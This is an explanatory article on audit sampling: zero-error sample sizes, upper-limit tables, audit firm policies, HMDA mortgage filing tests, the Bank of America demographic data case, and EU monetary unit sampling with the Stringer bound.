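# Audit sampling of records when full reconciliation is infeasible

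## What checking part of the records can show

Audit sampling means checking some of the records behind a report and using them to draw a conclusion about all of the records. Financial auditors have worked this way for decades, and health insurers, election officials and environmental regulators do much the same under other names. This saves labour but gives up certainty, so the auditor has to state how wrong the unchecked records could be. Fairly simple probability theory is enough to do that if the auditor has picked the records in a suitable way, though much of the trouble in practice comes from meeting that condition.

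In a hypothetical example, an ambulance service states in a one-page report that its crews answered 40,000 emergency calls last year and reached the patient within eight minutes on 92% of them. Each call has a record showing when the call came in and when the crew arrived. An auditor checks a record by comparing it with the vehicle's location log and the crew's own sheet, which takes about 15 minutes. Checking all 40,000 records would take 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of one person's work.

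### The terms

Full reconciliation means tracing every reported item to its underlying record, and every record to the report. The second check is needed because an auditor who starts only from the report won't find records that it leaves out.

The 40,000 calls are the population, meaning all the records the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. The auditor draws the sample from a list called the sampling frame, here an export from the dispatch computer. If the computer failed for two nights in March and the dispatchers recorded calls on paper, those calls are part of the population but missing from the frame, so no sample, however large, will include them.

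An error is a checked record that does not support what the service reported, such as a call reported as on time when the log shows the ambulance arriving after eleven minutes. The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, gives the example of a payment that a clerk booked to the wrong customer. This leaves the total owed by all customers unchanged, so an auditor testing that total may not want to treat it as an error. If the auditor cannot check a selected item as planned or in another suitable way, for example because the record is lost, the standard requires the auditor to count it as an error.

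The tolerable error is the largest error rate or amount that the auditor will accept. In the United States, the sampling rules are in *AS 2315*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less where the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more where other tests also provide evidence.

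Sampling risk is the risk that the sample differs from the population by chance. An auditor may accept a bad report because the sampled records were unusually clean, or reject a good one because they had unusually many errors. Auditors worry more about wrongful acceptance, since a wrongful rejection usually leads to further work that corrects it. Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as misreading a record or trusting a false one. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but doesn't prevent misreading. As the PCAOB notes, an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a large misstatement.

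An auditor cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded sales, so the PCAOB advises starting from the shipping documents. In a completeness test like this, the auditor takes independent evidence of activity and checks whether the records supplied contain it. For the ambulance service, that evidence might be the telephone company's own list of emergency calls.

### Three questions an auditor may be asking

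To decide whether to accept the report, the auditor needs to know only whether the error rate could plausibly exceed the tolerable error, not the rate itself.

To estimate how much error the whole report contains, the auditor makes a projection, which extends the error found in a sample to the whole population. In the PCAOB's worked example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of a thousand and finds overstatements of $3,000 in the fifty items checked. Those items are one twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. This is a best estimate that depends partly on which items happened to be sampled, and IAASA cautions that a projection may not be good enough to fix the amount of a correction in the accounts.

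The auditor may also want to know whether the report contains even one serious error. Suppose a dispatcher falsified the arrival time for a single patient who died. A random sample of 100 calls out of 40,000 has a 1 in 400 chance of including that record, and the auditor would have to check 38,000 calls to raise the chance to 95%. Sampling is close to useless for this purpose, so auditors looking for very rare events in large archives have to search for them instead.

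People often confuse these questions. A sample can justify accepting the ambulance report at a tolerable error of 5% even if many hundreds of arrival times are wrong, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a single time was falsified.

### Ways of choosing the records

In random selection, the auditor numbers the records in the frame and uses a random-number generator to choose among them. Systematic selection is a convenient substitute. To select 100 records out of 40,000, the auditor takes every 400th record, starting at a random place among the first 400. This works well unless the list has a repeating pattern that lines up with the interval. If a clerk tied the crews' sheets in bundles of 50 with the neatest sheet on top, an interval of 400 lands on the same position in every eighth bundle, and an unlucky start selects only the neatest sheets.

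Haphazard selection means picking records without any method while trying not to favour any. The PCAOB lists it as a way of obtaining a representative sample. IAASA also allows it, but not for statistical sampling, which by definition requires random selection and the use of probability theory to evaluate the result.

Block selection means checking every record in one stretch, such as all calls in June. Neighbouring records tend to resemble one another and differ from records elsewhere. June, for example, may have had good weather and a careful supervisor. IAASA therefore holds that a block would rarely support a valid inference about the whole.

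In purposive selection, the auditor chooses records by judgement, for example the largest or the most suspicious. Accountants call this testing specific items, and they do a lot of it because it is often the quickest way to find something wrong. But the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, treats it separately from sampling and states that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". The British counterpart, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), has the same rule and adds that such a test gives no audit evidence about the remaining records.

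Suppose that the ambulance auditor ignores this rule, picks the 100 calls with arrival times just under eight minutes because those are the most likely to be false, and finds 30 errors. Projecting 30% to the population gives 12,000 errors, which is probably far too many, since the auditor chose calls where errors were more likely. The 30 errors are real and belong in the audit report, but only as a count. If all 100 calls are clean instead, that is evidence about the rest only to the extent that the auditor was right about which calls were suspicious. If the actual problem is a clock that ran slow at one station, the calls just under eight minutes may be no worse than the others, or even better. The sample doesn't measure how good the auditor's judgement was, and such judgement can be badly wrong even when the person choosing tries to be fair, as Italian statisticians once found with their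 own census.

Auditors usually combine full checking with sampling. They check every record in a class that is too important to sample, draw a sample from the rest, and project only the errors found in the sample. The PCAOB has auditors add that projection to the errors found in the fully checked class. Auditors may also divide the population into groups and sample each one, but IAASA permits them to project a group's result only to that group.

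These rules are in force in late 2026, but some related text is changing. A small amendment to the American sampling standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 and changes only the paragraph on non-sampling risk. The FRC's current sampling standard is *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards that the Irish and British bodies adopt, proposed revisions in August to its standards on audit evidence, risk response and analytical procedures, but not to its sampling standard. Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) close on 15 December, and in its work plan the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the final versions in the last quarter of 2027.

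### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a share p of the ambulance records are errors. A record drawn at random is then clean with probability 1 − p. Two records are both clean with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large and n is not small, a wholly clean sample would be a remarkable piece of luck. The auditor decides how much luck is too much to believe in. With C for the desired confidence, the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample is the p that solves

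(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

For 95% confidence the right-hand side is 0.05. To find how many clean records rule out an error rate of 5% or more, set p to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The auditor rounds up to 59 records. If 5% of the records had errors, a random sample of 59 would contain no errors 4.85% of the time, and less often if the error rate were higher.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p, and that of 0.05 is nearly −3, so the highest compatible rate is about 3/n. A hundred clean records rule out rates above roughly 3%, three hundred rule out rates above roughly 1%, and three thousand rule out rates above roughly 0.1%.

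The 95% means that an auditor who uses this test on reports with an error rate of 5% or more will get a clean sample no more than about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular report has an error rate below 5%. To work out that chance, the auditor would also need some idea of how common bad reports are.

All this depends on random selection, because 1 − p is the chance of drawing a clean record only if whether a record is clean or bad doesn't affect its chance of selection. If a tenth of the ambulance records are paper sheets in a basement, half of those sheets are wrong, and all the computer records are right, the overall error rate is 5%. A random sample of 59 of all the records would contain no errors about one time in twenty. An auditor who avoids the basement would never find an error, whether the sample has 59 records or 5,900. For 5,900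 clean records, the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the true rate.

Blocks also fail when errors cluster on certain days. The service takes about 110 calls a day. Suppose every record is wrong on one day in twenty, when a careless supervisor is on duty, and every record is right on all other days. An auditor who picks one day at random and checks all 110 calls has a 95% chance of finding no errors. If the auditor instead draws 110 calls at random from the whole year, that chance is below half a percent. The 110 records from one day carry about as much information as a single record, because they are either all right or all wrong.

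### Why the size of the population hardly matters

A population ten times larger does not need a sample ten times larger to check its error rate. The chance that a drawn record is clean depends on the proportion of bad records in the sampling frame, and removing 59 records from 40,000 barely changes that proportion.

In a small population, the removal does reduce the number of records the auditor needs to check. If exactly 5% of the records are errors, the number of clean records needed for 95% confidence is 45 in a population of 100, 57 in a population of 1,000, and 59 in a population of either 40,000 or four million. IAASA lists the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations, and the PCAOB says there is "virtually no effect" unless the population is very small. IAASA makes one exception, for samples in which each unit of money is an item. In these samples,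 a larger total value requires a larger sample unless the amount of error the auditor can tolerate grows with it.

The same error rate means more bad records in a larger population. A rate of 3% means three bad records in a population of 100 and 1,200 in the ambulance service's 40,000. A sample of 59 is enough to assess the error rate, but that is little help to someone who cares about every wrong record.

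### When errors turn up

Real samples are often not clean. The auditor then wants the upper limit, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at the stated confidence. The logic is the same as before. For one error in n records, the auditor adds the chance of a clean sample to the chance of exactly one error, and looks for the p at which the two together fall to 5%:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

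Each further error adds another term, so in practice auditors use tables rather than solve the equations by hand. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes such tables in its guide to audit sampling. The figures below come from one that McGraw Hill reprints, and they assume a large population and 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Upper limit, 60 records | Upper limit, 100 records | Upper limit, 300 records |
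|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 20.8% | 12.8% | 4.4% |

With 100 records, each error adds one percentage point to the best estimate and more than one to the upper limit. An auditor who finds seven errors in 100 ambulance records would estimate that 7% of the calls, or 2,800, have wrong times, and could not rule out a rate as high as 12.8%, or about 5,100 calls. If the tolerable error was 10%, the auditor should not accept the report, even though the best estimate is below 10%, because the sample is too small to show whether the true rate is above or below that limit. The auditor can check more records or ask the service to review and correct its own files, the two options IAASA describes for a sample that has not given a reasonable basis for a conclusion.

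The PCAOB's illustration is consistent with these figures. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor may conclude that the risk is acceptably low if a sample of 60 items contains no errors, and too high if it contains two or more. The illustration leaves the case of exactly one error to professional judgement, but there is little room for judgement because one error in 60 puts the upper limit at 7.7%, and even at 90% confidence it is 6.4%. An auditor who wants to be able to accept at 5% after finding one error has to plan for 93 records at the start instead of 59.

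### What the large audit firms do

Audit firms seldom publish their sampling policies, so outsiders cannot easily tell how closely practice follows this arithmetic. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked the national sampling experts at the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms open-ended questions. The answers are more than ten years old and describe policy rather than what audit teams do, but they are unusually specific.

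For tests of controls, which check whether staff followed a rule such as approving each payment, half the firms used statistical approaches and half used non-statistical ones. Of the five that gave numbers, four used 90% or 90–95% confidence and one used 60–90%. Nearly all planned for no errors, with tolerable error rates between 5% and 10%. Christensen and colleagues calculated that these settings lead to samples of 22 to 59 records. The zero-error formula gives 22 for a 10% tolerable rate at 90% confidence and 59 for a 5% rate at 95%.

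Two respondents said that when a control test finds an error, a team may double the sample and accept if it finds no more. This is a little more lenient than it looks. With a first sample of 22 and a true error rate of 10%, the chance of wrongly accepting on the first try is 9.8%, and the second chance after a single error raises the total to about 12.2%. Another respondent's firm typically does not extend the sample, reasoning that more checking will probably just find more errors.

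Five firms permitted haphazard selection in control tests, and only one of them mentioned requiring a larger sample when it is used. The AICPA's guide suggests an increase of 10% to 50% for firms that do require one. It is not obvious what the increase achieves, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct any tendency of the auditor to favor some records over others, which is the objection to haphazard selection. Christensen and colleagues remark that a spreadsheet makes a random sample easy to draw.

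For tests of details, where the auditor checks the amounts themselves, four of the six firms emphasised statistical methods. Typical samples ranged from one item to 200, with most between 10 and 100. Each firm used a range of confidence levels, with a maximum of 95% or 96% and a minimum between 30% and 63%. By the zero-error formula, seven records without an error are enough for 30% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

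Auditors can accept a low confidence level for a sample because it is rarely their only evidence. In the PCAOB's model, the allowable risk of a wrong conclusion is the product of four risks: that errors arise, that the company's controls miss them, that the auditor's other checks miss them, and that the sample misses them. If the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, assumes that errors will certainly arise, expects the controls to miss half of them and gives the other checks a 30% chance of failing, then the sample may fail with probability 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. A confidence level of 67% is then enough. Without the controls and the other checks, the allowable risk for the sample falls to 5%. A low confidence level is therefore defensible for an auditor who knows the company well and has tested its systems, but not for an outsider who has little besides the records.

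The surveyed firms disagreed most about how to treat errors. All of them generally required teams to project errors from the sample to the population, but auditors can avoid this by classifying an error as an anomaly, meaning that it demonstrably does not represent the population. IAASA reserves this for "extremely rare circumstances" and requires extra work to prove it. One firm forbade it. At another, the respondent estimated that teams did it less than half of the times they sampled amounts, and they did not have to consult anyone outside the team. An auditor who finds one error in 60 records may be tempted to call it an anomaly, because that lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 7.7% to 4.9%, just under a tolerable rate of 5%.

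## Mortgage-lending reports: accepting or rejecting a whole filing

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), American mortgage lenders send the federal government a register of their loan applications every year. Each entry includes the loan amount, the lender's decision and the applicant's income, race, ethnicity and sex. Examiners use the registers to look for discrimination in lending, and community groups use them to see who gets loans in their area. FFIEC (2026), the council of federal banking regulators, counted 4,782 institutions that reported data for 2025. The largest registers have hundreds of thousands of entries, so examiners can't compare every entry with its loan file.

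Examiners must decide whether to let a filing stand or send it back for correction, and acceptance sampling is the standard method for such decisions. The inspector checks a random sample, counts the errors, and accepts or rejects the whole batch by a rule fixed in advance. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, the main purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

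### Origins in factory inspection

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories published the method in 1929. The US military adopted it in the Second World War for testing bullets, which could not all be tested because the test destroys them. The Army and the Navy each drew up tables, and a research group at Columbia University worked on the theory. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes how these efforts merged in 1950 into a single military standard.

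The last version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), covers data and records as well as goods. The department cancelled it in 1995 in favour of a nearly identical civilian standard, according to Cook, who writes about applied statistics. The international counterpart is ISO 2859-1. Its current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), came out in January and replaced one from 1999.

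### The operating characteristic curve

A simple sampling plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the largest number of errors at which the inspector still accepts. Take a hypothetical examiner who checks 50 records and accepts the filing if at most one is wrong. If a share p of all the records are errors, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding none plus the chance of finding exactly one:

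P(accept) = (1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49

At an error rate of 1%, the first term is 60.5% and the second 30.6%, so the examiner accepts about 91% of such filings. At 5% the terms are 7.7% and 20.2%, and the examiner accepts 28%. At 10% the examiner accepts only 3%.

The operating characteristic curve plots the chance of accepting a filing against the filing's error rate. It starts at 100% for a perfect filing and slopes downward. Only full reconciliation can accept every filing up to some error limit and reject every filing above it, but a larger sample makes the curve steeper. If the examiner checks 200 records and allows five errors, the chance of acceptance is 98% at an error rate of 1% and 6% at an error rate of 5%.

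Inspectors describe a plan by two points on its curve. The first is the acceptable quality level, the highest average error rate that still counts as satisfactory over a series of batches. The producer's risk, which here falls on the lender, is the chance of rejecting a batch exactly at this level. In the 50-record plan, with an acceptable level of 1%, the producer's risk is 9%. The second point is an error rate that the user of the data names as unacceptable. The consumer's risk, which here falls on regulators and the public, is the chance of accepting a batch that bad. The 50-record plan has a consumer's risk of 3% if the unacceptable rate is 10%, but 28% if it is 5%. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values from 1% to 20% for either risk.

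An auditor's tolerable error belongs at the consumer's end of the curve, though it is easily confused with the acceptable quality level. A plan with an acceptable quality level of 5% accepts most batches in which 5% of the records are wrong, but an auditor with a tolerable error of 5% wants to accept such a batch rarely, perhaps one time in twenty. An auditor who confuses the two will accept too many bad batches.

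### Two-stage samples and tighter inspection after failures

Inspectors can save work by splitting the sample, because the first part is usually enough to identify a very good or very bad batch. Under the military standard's double plans, the inspector immediately accepts the batch if the first sample has few errors and rejects it if there are many. If the count falls in between, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the combined total. Election auditors can stop after any ballot, which requires different mathematics.

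A single sample often gives the wrong result for a mediocre producer, but such a producer is less likely to pass every sample in a series. The Department of Defense therefore had inspectors switch to a stricter plan after rejecting two of any five or fewer consecutive batches. They returned to normal inspection after accepting five consecutive batches. If they rejected five batches while under the stricter plan, they stopped using sampling until the producer had fixed the cause. A producer with ten consecutive acceptances and few errors could qualify for smaller samples. ISO similarly says its own switching rules are meant to protect the consumer when quality falls and give the producer an incentive to keep it high.

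The effect is large even with the 50-record plan. A producer with 3% errors has a 56% chance of passing any one inspection, but a 74% chance of failing at least two out of five and so moving to the stricter plan. That chance is 7% for a producer with 1% errors and 98% for one with 5% errors.

This works well in a factory that ships a batch every day. Mortgage lenders file once a year, so five filings take five years, and by then the staff and the software may have changed. The federal guidelines for mortgage filings use a two-stage sample but have no switching rule.

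### How examiners test a mortgage filing

The guidelines come from FFIEC (2017) and apply to data that lenders collected in 2018 or later. The examiner draws a random sample of entries, asks the lender for the matching loan files, and compares the two. Any difference that the lender can't adequately explain is an error. The examiner counts errors separately for each data field, such as the loan amount or the lender's decision, and may test every field or only selected ones.

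The sample size and the thresholds depend on how many entries the filing has:

| Entries in the filing | Full sample | First sample | Errors in a field that lead to the second stage | Errors in a field that lead to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 | 30, or all if fewer | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 51–100 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 101–130 | 47 | 29 | 2 | 3 |
| 131–190 | 56 | 29 | 2 | 3 |
| 191–500 | 59 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
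| 501–100,000 | 79 | 35 | 2 | 4 |
| More than 100,000 | 159 | 61 | 2 | 4 |

For a lender with 1,000 entries, the examiner first checks 35. If no field has more than one error, the test ends. Otherwise, the examiner checks another 44 entries, looking at every field that had at least one error in the first sample and, optionally, at the fields that had none. If a field has four or more errors across the 79 entries, the lender must correct it throughout the register, which it then resubmits.

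The optional part of the review can change which fields a lender must correct. In one of the FFIEC's examples, a lender has 500,000 entries, and the first 61 sampled show errors in two fields, the lender's decision and the loan amount. The examiner goes on to the remaining 98 entries in the sample and finds four errors in a third field, the census tract. The lender has to correct that field too, although it would have passed if the other two had been clean.

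Some small differences don't count towards the thresholds. An application date may be off by up to three days and a loan amount by up to $1,000. For example, if the loan file has 4 June, a register date of 7 June is within the tolerance, but 8 June is an error. The form splits an applicant's race over eight fields, but the examiner counts at most one error across them per applicant.

Examiners may also order a correction when errors fall below the table's threshold, if they have good reason to think that errors in a field make analysis unreliable, for instance because a lender recorded many withdrawn applications as denials. They may order resubmission when a lender has left out reportable applications. Examiners draw the sample from the register, so they need a separate completeness test to find these omissions.

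Before 2018, a lender could also fail on the total number of faulty entries. Lenders with fewer than 100,000 transactions had to resubmit if 10% of the sampled entries had any error or if 5% had an error in the same field, according to Banking Exchange's *Parsing CFPB's HMDA Resubmission Guidelines*. The 2017 guidelines dropped the 10% test, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *FFIEC Issues HMDA Examiner Transaction Testing Guidelines* reported.

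The rule change made a big difference for lenders with scattered mistakes. Suppose an examiner tests 20 fields and each is wrong in 1% of entries, independently of the others. About 18% of entries then have at least one error, and a sample of 79 entries would have failed the old 10% test about 98% of the time. Under the present rules, the same lender passes in every field between 85% and 90% of the time, depending on how many fields the examiner reviews in the second stage. Whether this is too lenient depends on how the data are used, since scattered errors do little harm to a study of loan amounts alone but may do a good deal of harm to one that needs several correct fields for each applicant.

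The FFIEC guidelines appear to remain in force as of October 2026. They have no end date, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Examination Procedures* (2021) incorporate them. The credit-union regulator still had them on its website in February 2026. The reporting duty continues, though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has exempted banks and other deposit-taking lenders with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026.

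### How often an inaccurate field passes

The guidelines give no operating characteristic curve, but anyone can calculate one from the table. For a filing with 501 to 100,000 entries, a field can pass in three ways. It can have at most one error in the first 35 entries, two errors there and at most one in the other 44, or three errors there and none in the other 44. At an error rate of 5%, the calculation is:

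- at most one error in the first 35: 47.2%
- two errors, then at most one: 27.4% × 34.7% = 9.5%
- three errors, then none: 15.8% × 10.5% = 1.7%

The total is 58%. The next table gives the chance of passing at other error rates, with the 50-record plan for comparison. Each figure is for a single field and assumes that no other field has led the examiner to the second stage.

| True error rate in the field | 50 records, at most one error | Filing of 501–100,000 entries | Filing of more than 100,000 entries |
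|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 2% | 74% | 95% | 76% |
| 3% | 56% | 86% | 51% |
| 5% | 28% | 58% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

A lender in the middle column with errors in one of every twenty entries for a field is more likely to pass than fail. The error rate has to reach about 13% before the chance of passing drops to 5%. A field that passes may therefore have an error rate well above 5%, even though the correction threshold is four errors in 79, which the FFIEC's table expresses as 5.1%.

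The early stop accounts for part of this leniency. If examiners always checked all 79 entries and required correction at four errors, a field with 5% errors would pass 44% of the time instead of 58%, and one with 10% errors would pass 4% of the time instead of 14%. But the early stop also saves work on good filings. If only one field is tested and 1% of its entries are wrong, the examiner checks 37 entries on average instead of 79.

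The FFIEC holds the largest lenders to a stricter test. It doubles their sample but keeps the threshold at four errors, so the threshold falls from a nominal 5.1% of the sample to 2.5%. A larger filing doesn't in itself need a larger sample, but a 5% error rate does more damage at a large lender, where it may mean tens of thousands of wrong entries.

The risk to honest lenders grows with the number of fields. If 20 independent fields each have a 2% error rate, a lender in the middle group passes all of them at most 37% of the time, although it would pass any single field 95% of the time. Failing is less serious than having a factory batch rejected, because the lender has to correct only the fields that failed.

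### Passing is weak evidence of accuracy

If every lender in the middle group had errors in exactly 5% of its loan-amount entries, examiners would pass 58% of the filings and send back 42%. The filings that passed would be as inaccurate as those sent back, because the results would depend only on which records happened to be sampled. The test can distinguish good filings from bad ones only if lenders' error rates differ, and the more they differ, the more informative a pass is.

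In the imaginary example, the data improve only because the lenders that failed correct their registers. If the corrections are perfect, the average error rate falls from 5% to 2.9%. That is about as high as the average can be after testing and correction, whatever error rate the lenders start with, because filings with more errors fail more often. NIST calls this maximum the average outgoing quality level. It holds for the data as a whole if examiners test every filing, but it does not limit the error rate of any single lender.

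The calculations also assume that the examiner draws entries independently from the whole register. If so, clustered errors don't affect the results. Suppose a lender has 20 branches of equal size, and one always gets a field wrong while the others never do. The overall error rate is 5%, and with a random sample from the whole register, the field passes 58% of the time, just as if the errors were spread evenly. But if the examiner saves time by picking four branches at random and taking all 79 entries from them, the field passes 80% of the time.

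Even a proper random sample may miss a cluster of errors because the rest of the filing dilutes it. One careless loan officer among 200 adds only half a percentage point to the error rate, which no plan in the FFIEC's table would reliably detect. Factory inspectors deal with this by keeping batches uniform. The Department of Defense wanted each batch to come from essentially the same conditions at about the same time, and ISO applies its plans separately to each producer and each production process. When a lender uses several data systems, the FFIEC lets examiners sample the whole register, each system separately, or only the systems they consider risky.

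### False entries at Bank of America

Lenders must ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants may decline to answer. If an applicant declines over the telephone, the loan officer records that the applicant did not provide the information. An officer who would rather not ask the questions can record a refusal without asking them.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Bank of America found that, since at least 2016, many loan officers had recorded applicants as refusing to answer demographic questions without asking them. The bank had more than 4,500 loan officers and received an average of over 300,000 mortgage applications a year. In the first three months of 2020, 113 officers recorded a refusal on every application they took. The bank later identified about 290 more who had done so for a three-month period between 2016 and 2021. The CFPB concluded that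 these officers and others were not asking the questions. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A bank of this size would fall in the last row of the FFIEC's table, with a full sample of 159. If the 113 officers took an average share of the applications, they handled about 2.5% of the entries in the register. A field with errors in 2.5% of entries passes 63% of the time. The true share of false entries was probably higher, since the rate of recorded refusals across the bank had risen from 6% in early 2016 to 17% by early 2020. If false entries caused that whole rise, about 11% of entries were wrong, and the sample would almost certainly have failed, provided the examiner could recognise a false entry.

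But an examiner who followed the ordinary procedure could not have done so. The officers entered the false refusal in the application, and the bank's systems copied it into the register. The examiner would have compared the register with the loan file and found that they agreed. Neither a sample of 159 nor a check of all 300,000 applications would have shown any errors from this source. This is non-sampling risk, which the operating characteristic curve does not account for.

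The signs of a problem were in the pattern of entries and in evidence from outside the file. In 2013 the bank noticed that its refusal rate in one lending channel was about 13%, against about 10% at other large banks, and began a monthly report on individual officers. The companywide rate then fell by half. The bank ended the reports in 2016, and the rate began to climb again. In 2020 a single customer complaint led the bank to review its practices, and it found the 113 officers.

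Comparing officers is a powerful test because an honest officer is very unlikely to record only refusals. Officers handle an average of about 17 applications per quarter, based on the bank's figures. Even if half of all applicants declined to answer, an honest officer with 17 applicants would see all of them refuse only about once in 131,000 quarters. An officer with just one or two applications could reach a 100% refusal rate by chance, so a reviewer has to consider volume as well as the rate.

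To establish what happened in a particular case, the bank needed a record that the loan officer hadn't written. About three-quarters of its applications from 2016 to 2020 came by telephone. Its branch-based channel took more than half of all applications but did not record calls until 2021. The order required the bank to record telephone applications and regularly audit a representative sample of them. The bank also had to send managers each officer's monthly refusal rate and review every telephone application taken by any officer who exceeded its target rate for three months in a row. The sample covers all officers, while the full review examines clusters of refusals under individual officers that might make up only a small part of the sample.

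In 2023, before the order took effect, the bank told officers to flag the calls on which they had collected the information. When it listened to recordings of flagged calls, also before the order, it found that some officers still hadn't asked the questions. The bank paid a $12 million penalty. According to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* page, the agency ended the order on 5 June 2025 after finding that the bank had met its obligations. The order was meant to last five years, and Banking Dive noted that it ended three years early.

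## The European Union's budget: sampling by euro

Mortgage examiners count a wrong loan amount as one error whether the loan was for $50,000 or $5 million. An auditor of spending wants to know how much money was paid in error, and the number of faulty payments is a poor measure of that when payments differ greatly in size.

The European Commission's *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026) counts almost 328,000 payments in 2025, worth €166.7 billion in total. They ranged from a few hundred euros for a student exchange to billions for a single member state. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, must tell the European Parliament every year whether this spending followed the rules. It uses monetary unit sampling, in which each euro, not each payment, has the same chance of selection.

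Suppose an account of €10 million consists of 990 payments of €1,000 and ten payments of €901,000. The ten large payments make up 90% of the money, but a random sample of 100 payments has a 35% chance of including none of them. An auditor who selects every 100,000th euro is certain to check all ten.

### Selecting the euros

Another constructed account holds €10 million in payments of many sizes. The auditor will tolerate errors of up to €300,000, or 3% of the euros. She wants 95% confidence and expects to find no errors. At that confidence, a sample of n records with no errors rules out error rates above about 3/n. The same holds for euros, so she needs a sample of 100. Dividing €10 million by 100 gives a sampling interval of €100,000.

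The auditor lists the payments with a running total, picks a random starting point within the first €100,000, and then takes every 100,000th euro. With a start at euro number 37,000, the top of the list might look like this:

| Payment | Recorded amount | Running total | Selected euros it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €12,000 | €12,000 | none |
| B | €40,000 | €52,000 | 37,000 |
| C | €3,000 | €55,000 | none |
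| D | €230,000 | €285,000 | 137,000 and 237,000 |
| E | €800 | €285,800 | none |
| F | €61,000 | €346,800 | 337,000 |

An auditor cannot check a single euro on its own, so the auditor checks the whole payment that contains it. Over all possible starting points, payment B has a 40% chance of selection and payment E has a 0.8% chance. Payment D is larger than the interval, so the auditor will always select it. Auditors usually put such payments in the class they check in full.

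At the scale of the EU, large and small payments have vastly different chances of selection. The Court's audit population for 2025 was €130.8 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*. If the Court selected, for illustration, 600 euros from it, the sampling interval would be €218 million. A €300 grant would have about one chance in 727,000 of being selected, while a billion-euro payment to a national ministry would be certain to be selected. A payment that large can't be checked against one invoice, so the auditor has to trace the selected euro to a particular programme, project and claim.

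### From one error to an upper limit

Suppose payment B is recorded at €40,000 but its invoice is for only €30,000, and everything else in the sample is correct. The taint is the error divided by the recorded amount, here €10,000 / €40,000, or 25%. To project the error, the auditor multiplies the taint by the interval and gets €25,000.

The projection is larger than the error because the auditor had only a 40% chance of finding it. If many payments like B exist, the auditor will catch about 40% of them, so each one caught has to represent two and a half. In general, when the interval is J, an error e in a payment of b euros has a b/J chance of being found and projects to J × e/b. Multiplying the two gives e, so the projections, averaged over all possible starting points, add up to the true total error, whatever the sizes of the payments.

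A best estimate of €25,000 looks comfortable beside a tolerable error of €300,000. But the auditor must also add an allowance for sampling risk, because the unchecked payments may be worse than the sample. The usual way is the Stringer bound, which is built from the same kind of limits as the tables for counting errors. At 95% confidence, an auditor who finds no errors cannot rule out an average of 3.00 errors per sample of this size. The corresponding figures are 4.75 after one error and 6.30 after two. Kenneth Stringer's idea was to count each step up in this series only in proportion to the taint:

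- limit with no errors: 3.00 × €100,000 = €300,000
- addition for the error in payment B: (4.75 − 3.00) × 25% × €100,000 = €43,750
- upper limit: €343,750

The €343,750 limit consists of the best estimate, €25,000, and an allowance for sampling risk of €318,750. With unrounded factors the limit is about €343,300. Both limits exceed €300,000, so the auditor cannot accept the account.

If there are several errors, the auditor ranks them by taint, from largest to smallest. If the sample also contained an error with a taint of 60%, that error would rank first and add 1.75 × 60% × €100,000, or €105,000. The 25% error would rank second and add 1.55 × 25% × €100,000, or €38,750. The upper limit would be €443,750.

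One €10,000 error was enough to fail the account because the auditor had planned the smallest sample that could pass, and it could pass only if it contained no errors. With 115 selections, the same single taint would have given a limit of just under €299,000. Checking 15 more payments now is not quite the same as planning for 115, because a second attempt gives a bad account another chance to pass. Correcting payment B doesn't help much either. It removes €10,000 of known error but leaves a limit of €333,750, which is the allowance for payments the auditor has not seen.

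### Why the Stringer bound is usually too high

Stringer, of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, published the bound in 1963 without a proof. Auditors adopted it because it was easy to calculate and never seemed to come out too low. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) still lists it among the standard estimators.

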